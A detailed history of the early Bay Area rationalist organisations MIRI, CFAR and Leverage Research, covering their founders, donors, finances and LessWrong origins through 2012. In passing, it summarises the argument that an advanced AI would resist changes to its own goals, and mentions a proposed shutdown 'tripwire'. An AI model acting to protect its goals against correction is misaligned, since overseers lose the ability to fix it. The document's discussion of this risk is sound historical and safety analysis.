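# MIRI, CFAR and Leverage Research: the early Bay Area rationalist organisations, their donors and their social ties

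## What the three organisations were and the community they came from

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and Leverage Research are three American nonprofits that were closely linked from about 2011. They drew many of their staff, supporters and donors from the rationalist community, which had formed around the website LessWrong and was centred in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members tried to study and correct errors in their own reasoning, and many of them feared that advanced artificial intelligence would cause a catastrophe. Roughly, MIRI researched AI, CFAR taught reasoning and Leverage studied psychology, but the three overlapped a good deal in their first years.

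### The organisations in brief

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-educated AI researcher, founded MIRI, the oldest of the three organisations, in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. MIRI describes its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a machine might not share human values, and the institute turned to what researchers now call AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Today it does research and public outreach meant to prevent human extinction, and it argues for stopping AI development altogether until someone solves the alignment problem. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the public tax return that a US nonprofit files each year, lists 28 employees and spending of $6.5 million for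 2024.

CFAR runs workshops, usually several days long, on habits of thinking and decision-making. CFAR's *Mission* names four founders, Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch, and describes the aim as "an arena where rationality geeks can come trade notes" about how their minds work. Around eight part-time curriculum developers now run the programme, mostly from different places. It was once busier, and by July 2017 CFAR counted 909 workshop alumni, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The formal mission statement, which Charity Navigator's *Center for Applied Rationality* reproduces, extends beyond the workshops to research into "individual, collective, and artificial cognition", and the first task it lists is to search for ideas on how to align machine intelligence.

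Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research at the start of 2011 with a team of six. About a year later, he told LessWrong readers that the team had more than twenty people and aimed to make the world "a much better place, using the most effective means we ...". At its peak the project had 45 people across several organisations, including Paradigm Academy, a for-profit company that trained individuals and incubated start-ups. Leverage Research says the nonprofit part cost $3.8 million over eight and a half years. In a 2019 post, staff member Larissa Hesketh-Rowe called the earlier Leverage "essentially a small community" experimenting with early-stage research. Anders dissolved the wider project, now often called Leverage 1.0, in June 2019. The remaining institute turned to studying the history of science, passing on its earlier psychological methods, and finding what holds other sciences back.

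| | MIRI | CFAR | Leverage Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | July 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Incorporated July 2011, as the Feynman Foundation; 2012 by its own account | January 2011 |
| Renamed | 2013 | July 2012 | No change of name |
| Restructured | 2013, from outreach to mathematical research; 2023–2024, to public communication and policy | June 2020, when the pandemic halted its in-person workshops | June 2019, when Anders dissolved Leverage 1.0 |
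| Present status | Active; argues for a halt to AI development | Active; small, mostly remote, runs workshops | Small institute; its return for 2024 shows debts above assets |

Sources disagree on two of these dates. CFAR's *Form 990* for 2022 gives 2011 as the year of formation, because the legal shell existed a year before the organisation had its name. Critch's *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)* gives "between 2011 and 2012". The overview in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates MIRI's renaming to 2012, while MIRI itself gives 2013.

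### The ideas they shared

Around 2010, the worry about AI concerned machines that nobody yet knew how to build. The argument was that human intelligence is unlikely to be the highest level possible, so a machine could in principle exceed it. Such a machine would also be better than people at designing machines, including its own successor, and each improvement might make the next one easier. Nothing in this process guarantees good intentions, because being good at reaching goals doesn't determine which goals a machine has. A powerful system with slightly wrong goals could therefore do immense damage before anyone corrected it, so its makers would have to get the goals right in advance. The Singularity Institute's early tax returns, as quoted by Timelines Wiki, gave its sole purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose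 goals stay good for humanity.

A sceptic could reject the argument at several points. Self-improvement might slow down, or engineers might catch bad goals by ordinary trial and error. In 2010 there was no system on which to test either objection. People's views of the danger therefore depended on how they judged a long chain of abstract reasoning, which partly explains why those who worried about AI also came to care so much about reasoning itself.

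They could draw on psychological research, including work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showing that human judgement errs in predictable ways. One such error is scope insensitivity, which Critch mentions as a concern of CFAR's. People will give about as much to save a few thousand animals as to save a hundred times that number. Yudkowsky wrote about such biases on the blog *Overcoming Bias* from 2006, and those essays were the basis for LessWrong, which opened in 2009.

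The standard that LessWrong's writers set against human error was Bayesian reasoning, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. It treats a belief as a probability and fixes how far new evidence should move it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose someone gives a new drug a 10 percent chance of working, or odds of 1 to 9, and then sees a trial result that is three times as likely if the drug works as if it does not. The odds become 3 to 9, a 25 percent chance. Bayes' rule, which gives this result, is undisputed as mathematics. The bolder claim was that people could learn to think more like this about careers, politics or the future of technology, where the numbers are not given.

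Reading about biases does not seem to be enough to overcome them. CFAR concedes that they "still influence us even after we know they're there". This is a reason to hold workshops with exercises instead of publishing another book, but it is equally a reason to doubt that exercises will do much. *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026), a critical primer that likens the movement to a church, describes the movement's picture of human reason as "broken firmware in need of patching". The jibe is a fair description of CFAR's ambition, and CFAR later tried to measure whether its workshops worked.

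Effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to find, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good with given money or time, took shape in the same years. Its quantitative approach led some of its members to focus on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The world held about seven billion people in 2011, so cutting the chance of their extinction by one in a million would save 7,000 lives in expectation, without counting future generations. But nobody can measure so small a reduction, and a small change in a guess can outweigh any evidence about malaria nets. People who trusted careful reasoning with guesses found the case for working on AI compelling, while others thought such reasoning could justify almost anything.

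EA also gave funders a reason to support rationality training. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to the movement and since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $1,035,000 over two years for CFAR. According to its *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, Open Philanthropy valued the workshops mainly for introducing people to effective altruism or strengthening their ties to it, and secondarily for promoting better thinking for its own sake.

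### Why they met in the Bay Area

The Singularity Institute moved to the Bay Area from the Atlanta area in February 2005. This brought it closer to programmers who might join and technology investors who might fund it, and from 2006 both groups could meet at its yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. LessWrong then attracted people who lived elsewhere. A quarter of the site's users surveyed in 2013 had discovered it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, according to the Wikipedia article *Rationalist community*. Readers who wanted more contact with the community could move to Berkeley or Oakland, often into a house shared with other readers.

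Leverage set up its first physical location in New York and came to the Bay Area later. Kaufman (2022), in *Research Deprioritizing External Communication*, recalls that its members lived and worked in shared houses first in Brooklyn and then in Oakland, where he spent an evening in early 2014. But its people were already from the same community. By Anders's count, over half of the team in early 2012 came from LessWrong and the Singularity Institute.

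### Why one circle founded three bodies

If the future depends on a technical problem that most people don't take seriously because they reason badly, then progress is limited by a shortage of good reasoning. There are several ways to respond, and the direct one is to gather the few people who already see the problem and have them work on it. The Singularity Institute did this. Later, as MIRI, it defined its mission as developing "formal tools for the clean design and analysis of general-purpose AI systems", as quoted in the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

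Another way is to help more people see it. The journalist Jennifer Kahn, in a *New York Times* article quoted by Timelines Wiki, traced CFAR to this motive. Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Salamon, who had worked at the Singularity Institute since 2008, volunteered to find a way around this problem. But people who dismiss an argument aren't necessarily reasoning badly, since the argument itself may be at fault. A school of clear thinking also has a stake in the outcome if its founders hope its pupils will reach a particular conclusion. CFAR's staff and supporters argued for years over how much it should teach reasoning for any purpose and how much it should serve AI safety.

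Leverage asked a more basic question, which was how minds work. Its researchers suggested in 2011 and again in 2012 that progress in understanding people could make the researchers themselves more capable, including at understanding people, so that each advance would speed up the next. This is the idea of the self-improving machine applied to people. Leverage also differed from CFAR in method. CFAR began from published research on biases, while Anders had his own Connection Theory, which says that people have basic goals and that they hold beliefs and act so as to see those goals as attainable.

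The groups came to divide the work this way over some years, without agreeing to do so. Each set out to do whatever it thought mattered most, and their answers overlapped at first. In the summer of 2011 the Singularity Institute was itself teaching rationality, in a Rationality Boot Camp led by Jasen Murray, who then joined Leverage. In early 2012 Leverage had projects on existential risk, raising human intelligence and rationality training. The existential risk project included a study of how to persuade people to take advanced AI seriously. Leverage later ruled out work on AI as too risky and intelligence-raising drugs as unlikely to succeed soon, and it settled on psychology and training between June 2014 and May 2015.

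### What kinds of record exist

Tax returns are the most reliable evidence about the organisations' money. An officer signs each Form 990 under penalty of perjury, and it lists income, spending, assets and senior staff pay. Donors' names are usually withheld. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows $25.8 million in contributions in 2021 but does not name the donors. Very small nonprofits file only a short electronic notice, so there may be little financial detail for the earliest years. For-profit companies do not file Form 990s, so there are none for Paradigm Academy.

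Tax returns also don't show what the money bought. CFAR took in $9.09 million in 2023 and spent $9.41 million, according to ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality*. Those sums are too large for eight part-time developers alone, but CFAR is also the legal home of other projects. Returns are most useful as a check on other sources. The yearly spending in ProPublica's *Leverage Research* adds up to about $2.8 million for 2012 to 2018, or $3.1 million with the whole of 2019. Leverage's own figure of $3.8 million covers all the nonprofits in the project, so if both are right, at least $700,000 went through sister organisations or was spent in 2011.

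The organisations' own histories are good evidence of their aims and, where they admit failure, of what went wrong, but weaker evidence of what they achieved. Leverage warns that it pieced together parts of its history from documents, notes, interviews and memory, because much of the work left no written record. LessWrong's *Leverage Research* reports that Leverage's inquiry into the experiences of former staff, which followed public accounts of harm, contacted 45 people and interviewed 15. Matthew Fallshaw, who led the inquiry, sat on the board of Paradigm Academy and had been a director of MIRI from 2014 to 2017. Because an insider led the inquiry and only a third of those contacted were interviewed, it can establish that certain experiences occurred, but not how common they were.

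Grant write-ups show how much a funder recommended and the reason it gave publicly. According to Open Philanthropy, someone other than the grant's investigator wrote its 2016 page on CFAR, and CFAR's staff reviewed the text before publication. The published page still includes "some doubts about CFAR's management and operations".

Forum posts are useful because they are dated. Anders's introduction of early 2012 shows what he told LessWrong before anyone knew how the project would end, and the comments below it record the first objections. Pseudonymous posts are harder to weigh because a reader can't tell from the name how close the writer was to the events. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (BayAreaHuman, 2021), which lists claims about life inside the group, is one example. Signed accounts by former staff are easier to weigh, though each writer can vouch only for what they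 saw. Zoe Curzi was the first of these former staff to publish at length. Leverage accepts that her negative experiences were genuine but disputes much of the substance of her account.

Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* records a local joke that compared Leverage to a CIA mind-control programme of the 1950s and named the investor Peter Thiel, an early funder, as its patron. The joke is evidence only of Leverage's reputation. Laurenson asked Thiel and other Leverage funders for comment, and all declined.

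## 2000–2011: The Singularity Institute and the start of LessWrong

### From building AI quickly to making it safe

On 1 January 2000, almost seven months before the Singularity Institute existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, published *The Plan to Singularity*, his case for founding it. He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's, and he proposed to reach it with a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could repeatedly redesign itself. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

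He was in a hurry because he feared nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He thought it was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he expected that a superhuman AI could prevent this if it came first. He hoped that volunteer programmers would write the core software in the open, as they had written the Linux operating system, and that companies would then build an industry on it, beginning with tools for finding errors in other programs. He wrote that supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI, or evade the regulations if they passed. A nonprofit would pay for the first prototype. He expected the nonprofit to start with one or two full-time developers and come to depend on Silicon Valley millionaires, and this forecast proved much more accurate than his timetable.

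Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, incorporated the institute in Georgia on 27 July 2000. It worked mainly over the internet at first and began taking donations in April 2001, after it received its tax exemption. By September 2000 Yudkowsky had already marked large parts of the plan obsolete, because he now thought that a private team might build the seed AI without the support of a whole industry. In July 2001 the institute did start on one part of the plan, a programming language for AI work called Flare, but it cancelled the project in 2003.

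At first Yudkowsky saw no need to make the AI safe. In the late 1990s, he recalls in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he argued that a superintelligence would be moral. In 2000 he began to work full-time on how to give an AI a morality, according to his essay *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), the first long result of this work, describes the design features that a benevolent AI would need and analyses how its psychology would differ from a human's and how far its designers could control those differences.

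The institute was therefore working on safety within a year of its founding, but Yudkowsky still meant to build the AI soon. He dates the real break to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and concluding that, if they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone, including him. He writes that even after he took up Friendly AI, he had not felt that failure was possible. He had also told himself that a project that slowed down for safety would only lose to projects that didn't care about it.

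He came to reject that argument. If a safe AI requires a certain level of understanding, a team that falls short will cause a disaster even if every rival team understands less. In his words, he was "not being graded on a curve". He concluded that the only safe policy was to stop until he knew how to do it properly. He admits that this was hard to say in a field where people won respect by having code or promising to write some.

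Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in a comment that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss important things. He also expected solving safety to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so whoever solved safety first was unlikely to build that AI first. Another reader replied that building it first has no value unless the result is good. Both points can be true, in which case a careful group cannot win the race but cannot safely ignore it either.

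The dated record supports Yudkowsky's account, although he wrote it six years after the event and people tend to simplify the story of how they changed their minds. The institute dropped Flare in 2003. In 2004 Yudkowsky published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, in which he proposed that a superhuman AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. He later described everything he had written in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete" on his personal website.

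The institute's tax returns reflected the change more slowly. According to Timelines Wiki, the stated purpose in the 2006 return was still to "create" a Friendly AI. From 2007 it was to "develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that can work across as many fields as a person can. In 2010 it finally became "to develop the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, along with a broader aim of helping humanity survive future technology.

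### Emerson, Thiel and the Singularity Summit

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told his mailing list that the institute needed an executive director. It appointed Tyler Emerson to the post in March 2004 and asked him to raise money and build a larger community of supporters. A volunteer, Michael Anissimov, became advocacy director a month later, and supporters in Canada set up a branch there the same year.

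Emerson was in charge when the institute moved to the Bay Area in February 2005. By the end of that year, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel had agreed to match donations in a winter fundraiser. Thiel joined the board of advisers on 13 February 2006, six days before the fundraiser closed, and remained an important funder until 2015. The advisers later included the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Aubrey de Grey, who works on the biology of ageing, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of the Wikipedia article from that time, which also lists the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil as a director.

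Kurzweil and Thiel helped the institute start the Singularity Summit, a public conference on AI and other emerging technologies. The first took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The second was in San Francisco in 2007, and the Summit then ran every year until 2012, twice in New York and otherwise in the Bay Area. Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader deciding whether to donate, went through the institute's tax returns for 2002 to 2009 and reported in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) that the 2007 Summit cost $101,577. Admission was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge fees and take sponsors. In 2010 the event made a surplus. By August 2011 it drew about 1,000 people, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011).

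The Summit therefore gave the institute publicity at very little cost, including coverage in magazines such as *TIME* and *Popular Science*. Reinhart thought it also made the subject more respectable, so that experts could work on it with less fear of ridicule, though he granted that a conference's success is hard to judge because most of the benefits come later. The programme covered much more than the institute's own concern. When the institute sold the event in December 2012, the LessWrong writer Joshua Fox welcomed the sale because, he said, the Summit had always been "off-topic".

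The Summit also had social effects. Zack Davis, a long-standing member of the rationalist community, did not attend the 2008 conference in San Jose, but he went to a gathering afterwards for readers of *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about errors in reasoning. There he met Michael Vassar, who would soon run the institute. Davis (2025) has published a transcript in which he and Vassar discuss that evening with Cade Metz, a *New York Times* reporter. Metz, who had read Davis's diary, remarks that the group ended the night at a shared house and that the question on people's minds was whether AI would kill them.

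Under Emerson the institute also paid for an attempt to build general AI, despite Yudkowsky's decision to stop. In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with his own company, director of research. The next year a grant from the institute helped to start OpenCog, an open-source project that Goertzel led, using software donated by his company. Eleven interns worked on it in the summer of 2008 with funding from Google. The institute lost interest in OpenCog after Emerson left in early 2009, and Goertzel gave up the research post in 2010. That October he published an essay rejecting what he called the institute's "Scary Idea". So for several years, although its best-known researcher had a view, the institute had no single position on whether anyone should be building general AI.

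### Essays as a way to find people

Long before he began to blog, Yudkowsky saw writing about rationality as a way to recruit colleagues. In his April 2003 message asking for a director, he also asked for "extremely bright programmers", whose attention he hoped to attract with a book on the theory and practice of rationality. He had just decided that he couldn't yet build a safe AI, so he needed colleagues who could help him find out how. His experience suggested that they would also need to be good at noticing their own mistakes. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* ends with his discovery that he could do everything expected of him and still fail, and he writes that his "training as a rationalist" began there.

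Others have described the purpose more broadly. Davis argues that newcomers tend to think talk of a Singularity sounds like religion, so Yudkowsky had to "back up" and teach a way of thinking before people would listen to him about AI. Vassar recalls in the transcript that he and others believed people wanted to find the truth but were bad at it, and that the remedy was to teach them how and convince them that a great deal depended on it. These are memories and interpretations from 2025, whereas the 2003 message shows what Yudkowsky intended at the time. The accounts are broadly compatible, since a book that drew in programmers could also prepare a larger public.

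Yudkowsky worked toward the book by writing essays. He had published an introduction to Bayesian reasoning in 2003 and a longer discussion of what makes a good explanation in 2005. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences, his main series of essays. He finished them on LessWrong in April 2009. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected slower progress spread across many competing projects.

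LessWrong, which opened in February 2009, let readers publish as well as comment. In its list of achievements for 2009, quoted on Timelines Wiki, the institute credited LessWrong with introducing the ideas about bias and rationality that it believed people needed in order to think about safe AI and where to give money. It also called the site "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation) and said that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there.

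Anyone who had read hundreds of pages by Yudkowsky and wanted more was likely to be patient, comfortable with abstract argument and already inclined to trust him. Most people who found the style grating or the method empty went away. One commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* compared the institute's approach to spending a lifetime thinking about how to write the Great American Novel before writing any of it. Members could criticise each other's arguments through the site's votes and comments, but the critics had usually read the same essays.

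On 28 February 2010 Yudkowsky published the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which reached a different audience. He released the story free, in instalments, until March 2015. In this retelling Harry's adoptive father is a scientist, and Harry tries to investigate magic by experiment. His successes and mistakes illustrate the lessons of the Sequences. The story also brought in money: when the institute asked nearly all of those who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across the institute, four named the story.

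### Vassar, Salamon and the visiting fellows

Michael Vassar announced himself as president on 16 February 2009, the month LessWrong opened, and held the post until 2012. His interests went well beyond AI. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, interviewed members of the institute and published his notes. Karnofsky (2011) records that Vassar was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", which would gather recognised experts to make sense of the research on popular but confusing topics such as diet. If the group succeeded, its work would be useful in itself and would also show that making sense of the world is a general skill. The rationality project had the same premise, and diet was a better subject than AI for testing it because other people could check the answers.

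Anna Salamon, who joined the institute in 2008, worked on forecasting and on getting its ideas into universities. In 2009 she gave an invited talk on long-term AI forecasting at the Santa Fe Institute and two talks at that year's Summit. In one of the Summit talks, she roughly estimated the value of finding out which problems matter most. She also argued, in a paper she co-wrote, that people should assign probabilities to many possible outcomes of AI instead of telling stories about one. By early 2011 she and Carl Shulman, another researcher, were looking for any academic outlet that would publish the institute's work.

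The visiting fellows programme began in 2009, after a smaller summer internship scheme in 2008. It brought students and other promising people to live and work with the institute's staff for a few months. The institute gave them room and board and paid some of them $1,500 a month. By 2011 Jasen Murray was running the programme, which cost about $15,000 a month. Some fellows were then trying to model what a friendly AI would be, and to improve updateless decision theory, an account of rational choice that came out of discussions on LessWrong. Others were thinking about ways to raise human intelligence, or about why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations.

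Staff described the programme to Karnofsky mainly as a way to bring interesting people into contact with the institute, and said that it had "almost paid for itself" in donations. It produced some papers, but its main result was a group of people who had lived together, argued about the same questions and often stayed in touch. The programme ended in its existing form in March 2011, and that summer Murray replaced it with the Rationality Boot Camp, about ten weeks of training in reasoning.

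### Money, staff and research by 2011

The institute was still small, with gross receipts of $631,794 in 2009, according to figures its chief operating officer, Amy Willey Labenz, sent to Karnofsky. Its tax returns on ProPublica show revenue of $914,898 in 2010 and $946,356 in 2011. Much of the later growth came from the Summit rather than donors. Contributions fell from $756,002 in 2010 to $664,211 in 2011, while programme income, which Reinhart identifies with the Summit in the earlier returns, rose from $158,891 to $282,134. Spending rose by nearly half to $955,744, leaving a small deficit in 2011.

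Reinhart found that the institute relied on a few large donors rather than the many small ones he had expected. In 2007, Thiel and two other men gave a total of $323,000. The institute took in more than it spent in every year he examined except 2008, but its reserves would not have covered a full year of work. Its financial controls were also weak. In November 2009, Willey Labenz, then an intern, discovered that two people working for the institute had stolen from it. The loss was $118,803, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts. The institute hired her as chief compliance officer the next month. In 2012 it won court judgments for the full amount, but by that July it had recovered only several thousand dollars.

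In February 2011 the Singularity Institute had four full-time employees. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, Willey Labenz $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. A few researchers received the fellows' stipend. Staff told Karnofsky that they were still laying the groundwork for a project to build a friendly AI, and that the project itself might one day cost several million dollars a year.

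The central theoretical question in this groundwork was how a machine could keep rewriting its own program without changing its overall goal. Yudkowsky suspected that an advanced mind would tend to protect its goals, since a version of itself that wanted something else would not pursue what it wants now. In that case, the goals of the first mind able to improve itself might determine the future of the world, and a small error at the start would be permanent. He hoped to develop a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself, including the part that does the modifying, but had not published one by 2011.

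The institute had published mostly philosophy and forecasting. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. One is about biases in how people judge such risks, and the other is about AI as a danger and a possible help. In 2009 staff and fellows presented four papers at conferences on computing and philosophy. Shulman and his co-authors discussed machine ethics in two of them, and in another he considered whether arms control could work when AI might improve itself very quickly. In a more mathematical paper, the visiting fellow Peter de Blanc examined whether expected utility, the usual measure of how good a choice is, has a definite value for an idealised general AI. The institute also made *The Uncertain Future*, a website where visitors could enter their own estimates about technology and see what these implied for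 the coming century.

Karnofsky agreed that unsafe AI could threaten humanity's existence and that safe AI would be enormously valuable, but he doubted that this team was making the safe outcome more likely. Its publications were in philosophy, whose relevance he questioned, and it had no patents, no successful products and few endorsements from experts. He reasoned that people with rare insight into intelligence should be able to achieve something outsiders would recognise.

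The staff accepted part of this criticism. They said they had changed direction several times, and that Flare might have become an impressive achievement if Yudkowsky had not decided it was the wrong problem. They were trying to publish in academic journals, and they pointed to the support of Thiel and of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to their ideas and had found nobody. They disagreed outright with Karnofsky about products and patents, arguing that any general advance they released might help somebody else build an unsafe AI first. He replied that they could prove themselves in harmless areas, such as speech recognition or translation. Withholding research may be prudent, but it leaves donors with little to judge except the people and their arguments. Karnofsky said he would wait for better evidence,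 and in May 2012 he published a much longer critique on LessWrong.

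## 2011–2013: CFAR and Leverage Research are founded, and the Singularity Institute becomes MIRI

### The summer camps and the Feynman Foundation

CFAR grew out of two courses in reasoning that the Singularity Institute ran in the summer of 2011. A week-long "minicamp" began on 28 May, and the Rationality Boot Camp ran from mid-June into August. The articles of incorporation for the Feynman Foundation, CFAR's first legal name, are dated 18 July. The US tax authority approved its charitable status on 26 July, according to Timelines Wiki.

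People in the community have since asked whether CFAR started as an institute programme and only later broke away. In its strategic plan of August 2011, the Singularity Institute proposed to "spin off rationality training to another organization" so that it could focus on Friendly AI research. The plan and the incorporation papers together make it very likely that the founders intended a separate organisation by mid-July at the latest. The papers alone would be weak evidence, because the name "Feynman Foundation" does not indicate the organisation's purpose. It is unclear whether anyone had decided on a separate organisation before the first minicamp, since nobody knew then whether the camps would be worth repeating.

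A LessWrong reader commenting on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) asked why the institute was giving up rationality training but not the Singularity Summit, if it wanted to concentrate on research. The institute probably kept the Summit for the money, because the plan described it as "beginning to yield a profit". Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in November 2011, gave another reason for helping to launch CFAR in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012): his internal list of reasons included the need for the institute's own people to become more rational.

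The new group's organisers at first called it the "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org", and it relied on the institute for support while they recruited staff. In March 2012 they offered LessWrong readers prizes for inventing exercises to teach particular thinking skills. On the same day Salamon announced three more minicamps, for May, June and July. She had advertised the 2011 minicamp as about "Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk", but the new ones were only about "Rationality and Awesomeness". The change of title is only slight evidence, but it fits the group's hope of attracting people with no particular interest in AI.

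The institute announced the name Center for Applied Rationality on 8 May 2012, and the corporation legally adopted it on 10 July. In August CFAR held its first summer programme for high school students, a free camp on mathematics and rationality called SPARC, at the University of California, Berkeley. Of CFAR's four founders, Salamon was executive director and Julia Galef was president until the end of 2016.

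### Anders's plan and the first money for Leverage

Geoff Anders, a doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers University in New Jersey, began with a much larger plan than a school. He told Laurenson that he had mapped out his life as a teenager. He would work out the answers in philosophy first, then in psychology, and use what he learned about individuals to understand groups and societies. He would then know what to change and how to build teams that could change it. In 2024 he produced a diagram of the plan with about ten connected boxes. The first box reads "Answer all philosophical questions" and the last "Improve the world as much as possible".

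Anders had admired revolutionaries such as Lenin and Gandhi, but he noticed that most revolutions were bloody and that some failed. He concluded that he should understand the world before trying to change it. He was also inspired by Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, in which a mathematician foresees the fall of a galactic empire and sets up a secret society of scientists to shorten the dark age that will follow. He recalled this more than a decade later and may have tidied the story, but he did mention a guiding plan when he introduced himself on LessWrong in January 2012. One reader who looked up the plan objected to its "burdensome details", LessWrong's term for conditions that each make a story less likely to come true. A plan with ten independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of working, has only about a 35 percent chance of working as a whole.

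The group began with no funding. Its members considered calling it the World Improvement Network, or WIN. Nevin Freeman had been a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, then worked at a start-up and gave half his salary to people working on AI. After meeting Anders, he gave the money to him instead, and later became the fifth person to join the group. Anders's then wife, also a philosopher, went to work at the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2011.

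Anders made his case to Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, in Tallinn's New York hotel room during a Singularity Summit. He argued that a lack of insight into human behaviour, not a shortage of money, ambition or technology, held back solutions to the world's worst problems. He also showed Tallinn a spreadsheet recording more than a hundred hours of work a week. Tallinn soon provided $100,000, and Peter Thiel later gave larger sums.

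Laurenson's account leaves the year of this meeting uncertain, because it places the pitch at "that year's" Summit just after mentioning that Anders founded Leverage in 2011 and incorporated it in 2012. The Summit was in New York on 15 and 16 October 2011 and in San Francisco in October 2012, according to Timelines Wiki. If the two men did meet in New York during a Summit, it was therefore in October 2011. That date also fits with Leverage having set up its first premises, in New York, by January 2012.

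### How LessWrong received Leverage

Muehlhauser posted the introduction on LessWrong at Anders's request. Leverage's team had doubled twice in a year, and Anders named some of the people it had drawn from the community, including Jasen Murray and Justin Shovelain. Shovelain had spent two years as a visiting fellow and led the Singularity Institute's research on raising human intelligence. Although the institute was losing people to Leverage, its director was helping to publicise the group, so the two organisations evidently saw each other as allies at this point.

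Muehlhauser was also the first to ask hard questions about Leverage. He asked how much of its work depended on Connection Theory, Anders's own theory of the mind, which cited almost no psychological research, and whether the rest of the team shared Anders's methods. He advised answering such concerns openly before they grew, which he called a lesson of his recent experience at the institute. Anders replied that only two or three of his more than twenty colleagues shared his views on method. He said he thought the theory was false but useful, and that someone who thought it useless would still be welcome.

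Other readers asked for results. Anders offered his own productivity as evidence. He had worked more than 13 hours a day for over two years, with only occasional days off, which he credited to his theory. He expected to reproduce the effect in other people and said that a failure would be obvious. One commenter answered that self-help techniques often work for the person who invents them and for few others. Another asked about the quality of the work, since a person can tidy a closet for hours without the concentration needed to read a dense paper. Someone later asked for an update. One very motivated founder's long hours can't show that his theory caused them, so the evidence had to come from the promised test with other people.

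Leverage was at first seen as open. Muehlhauser praised it for the number of documents it made public, and Anders promised many more. Doubts about its openness arose later, when the documents were out of date. One reader of *Evidence for Connection Theory*, a LessWrong page about a Leverage document from 2011, asked whether the group still endorsed the theory and what it was doing. Another hoped to write an article on the subject but warned that much of what people knew was rumour. In a later apology on the EA Forum, Anders said that Leverage had tried to explain itself in 2011 and 2012, had failed to make people understand, and had then decided to concentrate on research instead.

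### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

The institute faced tougher questioning from Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he had called it a shame that many people laughed off the risks of AI, but said he did not consider the institute a strong choice for donors. He debated the matter with Tallinn in May and June 2011. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined their first telephone call. In the published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed what useful safety research might look like so long before the technology existed. Tallinn suggested "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky thought some of the institute's work resembled designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

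Karnofsky published his long critique on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. GiveWell as a whole stood behind the decision not to recommend the institute, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments. According to his summary, the institute assumed that a machine would act to maximise a "utility function", a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, and therefore argued that someone had to work out a safe function in advance.

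Karnofsky's first objection was that carrying out this programme would be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute built such a machine, wrote what it believed was a proof of safety, and had a hundred of the world's best-qualified people check it, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent. He thought the proof might contain a mistake, or its mathematical definition of safety might not match what people want. The machine might also have a false picture of the world that became apparent only after it had changed a great deal. He cited a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai about cryptography, where researchers still find errors in security proofs after decades of practice. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

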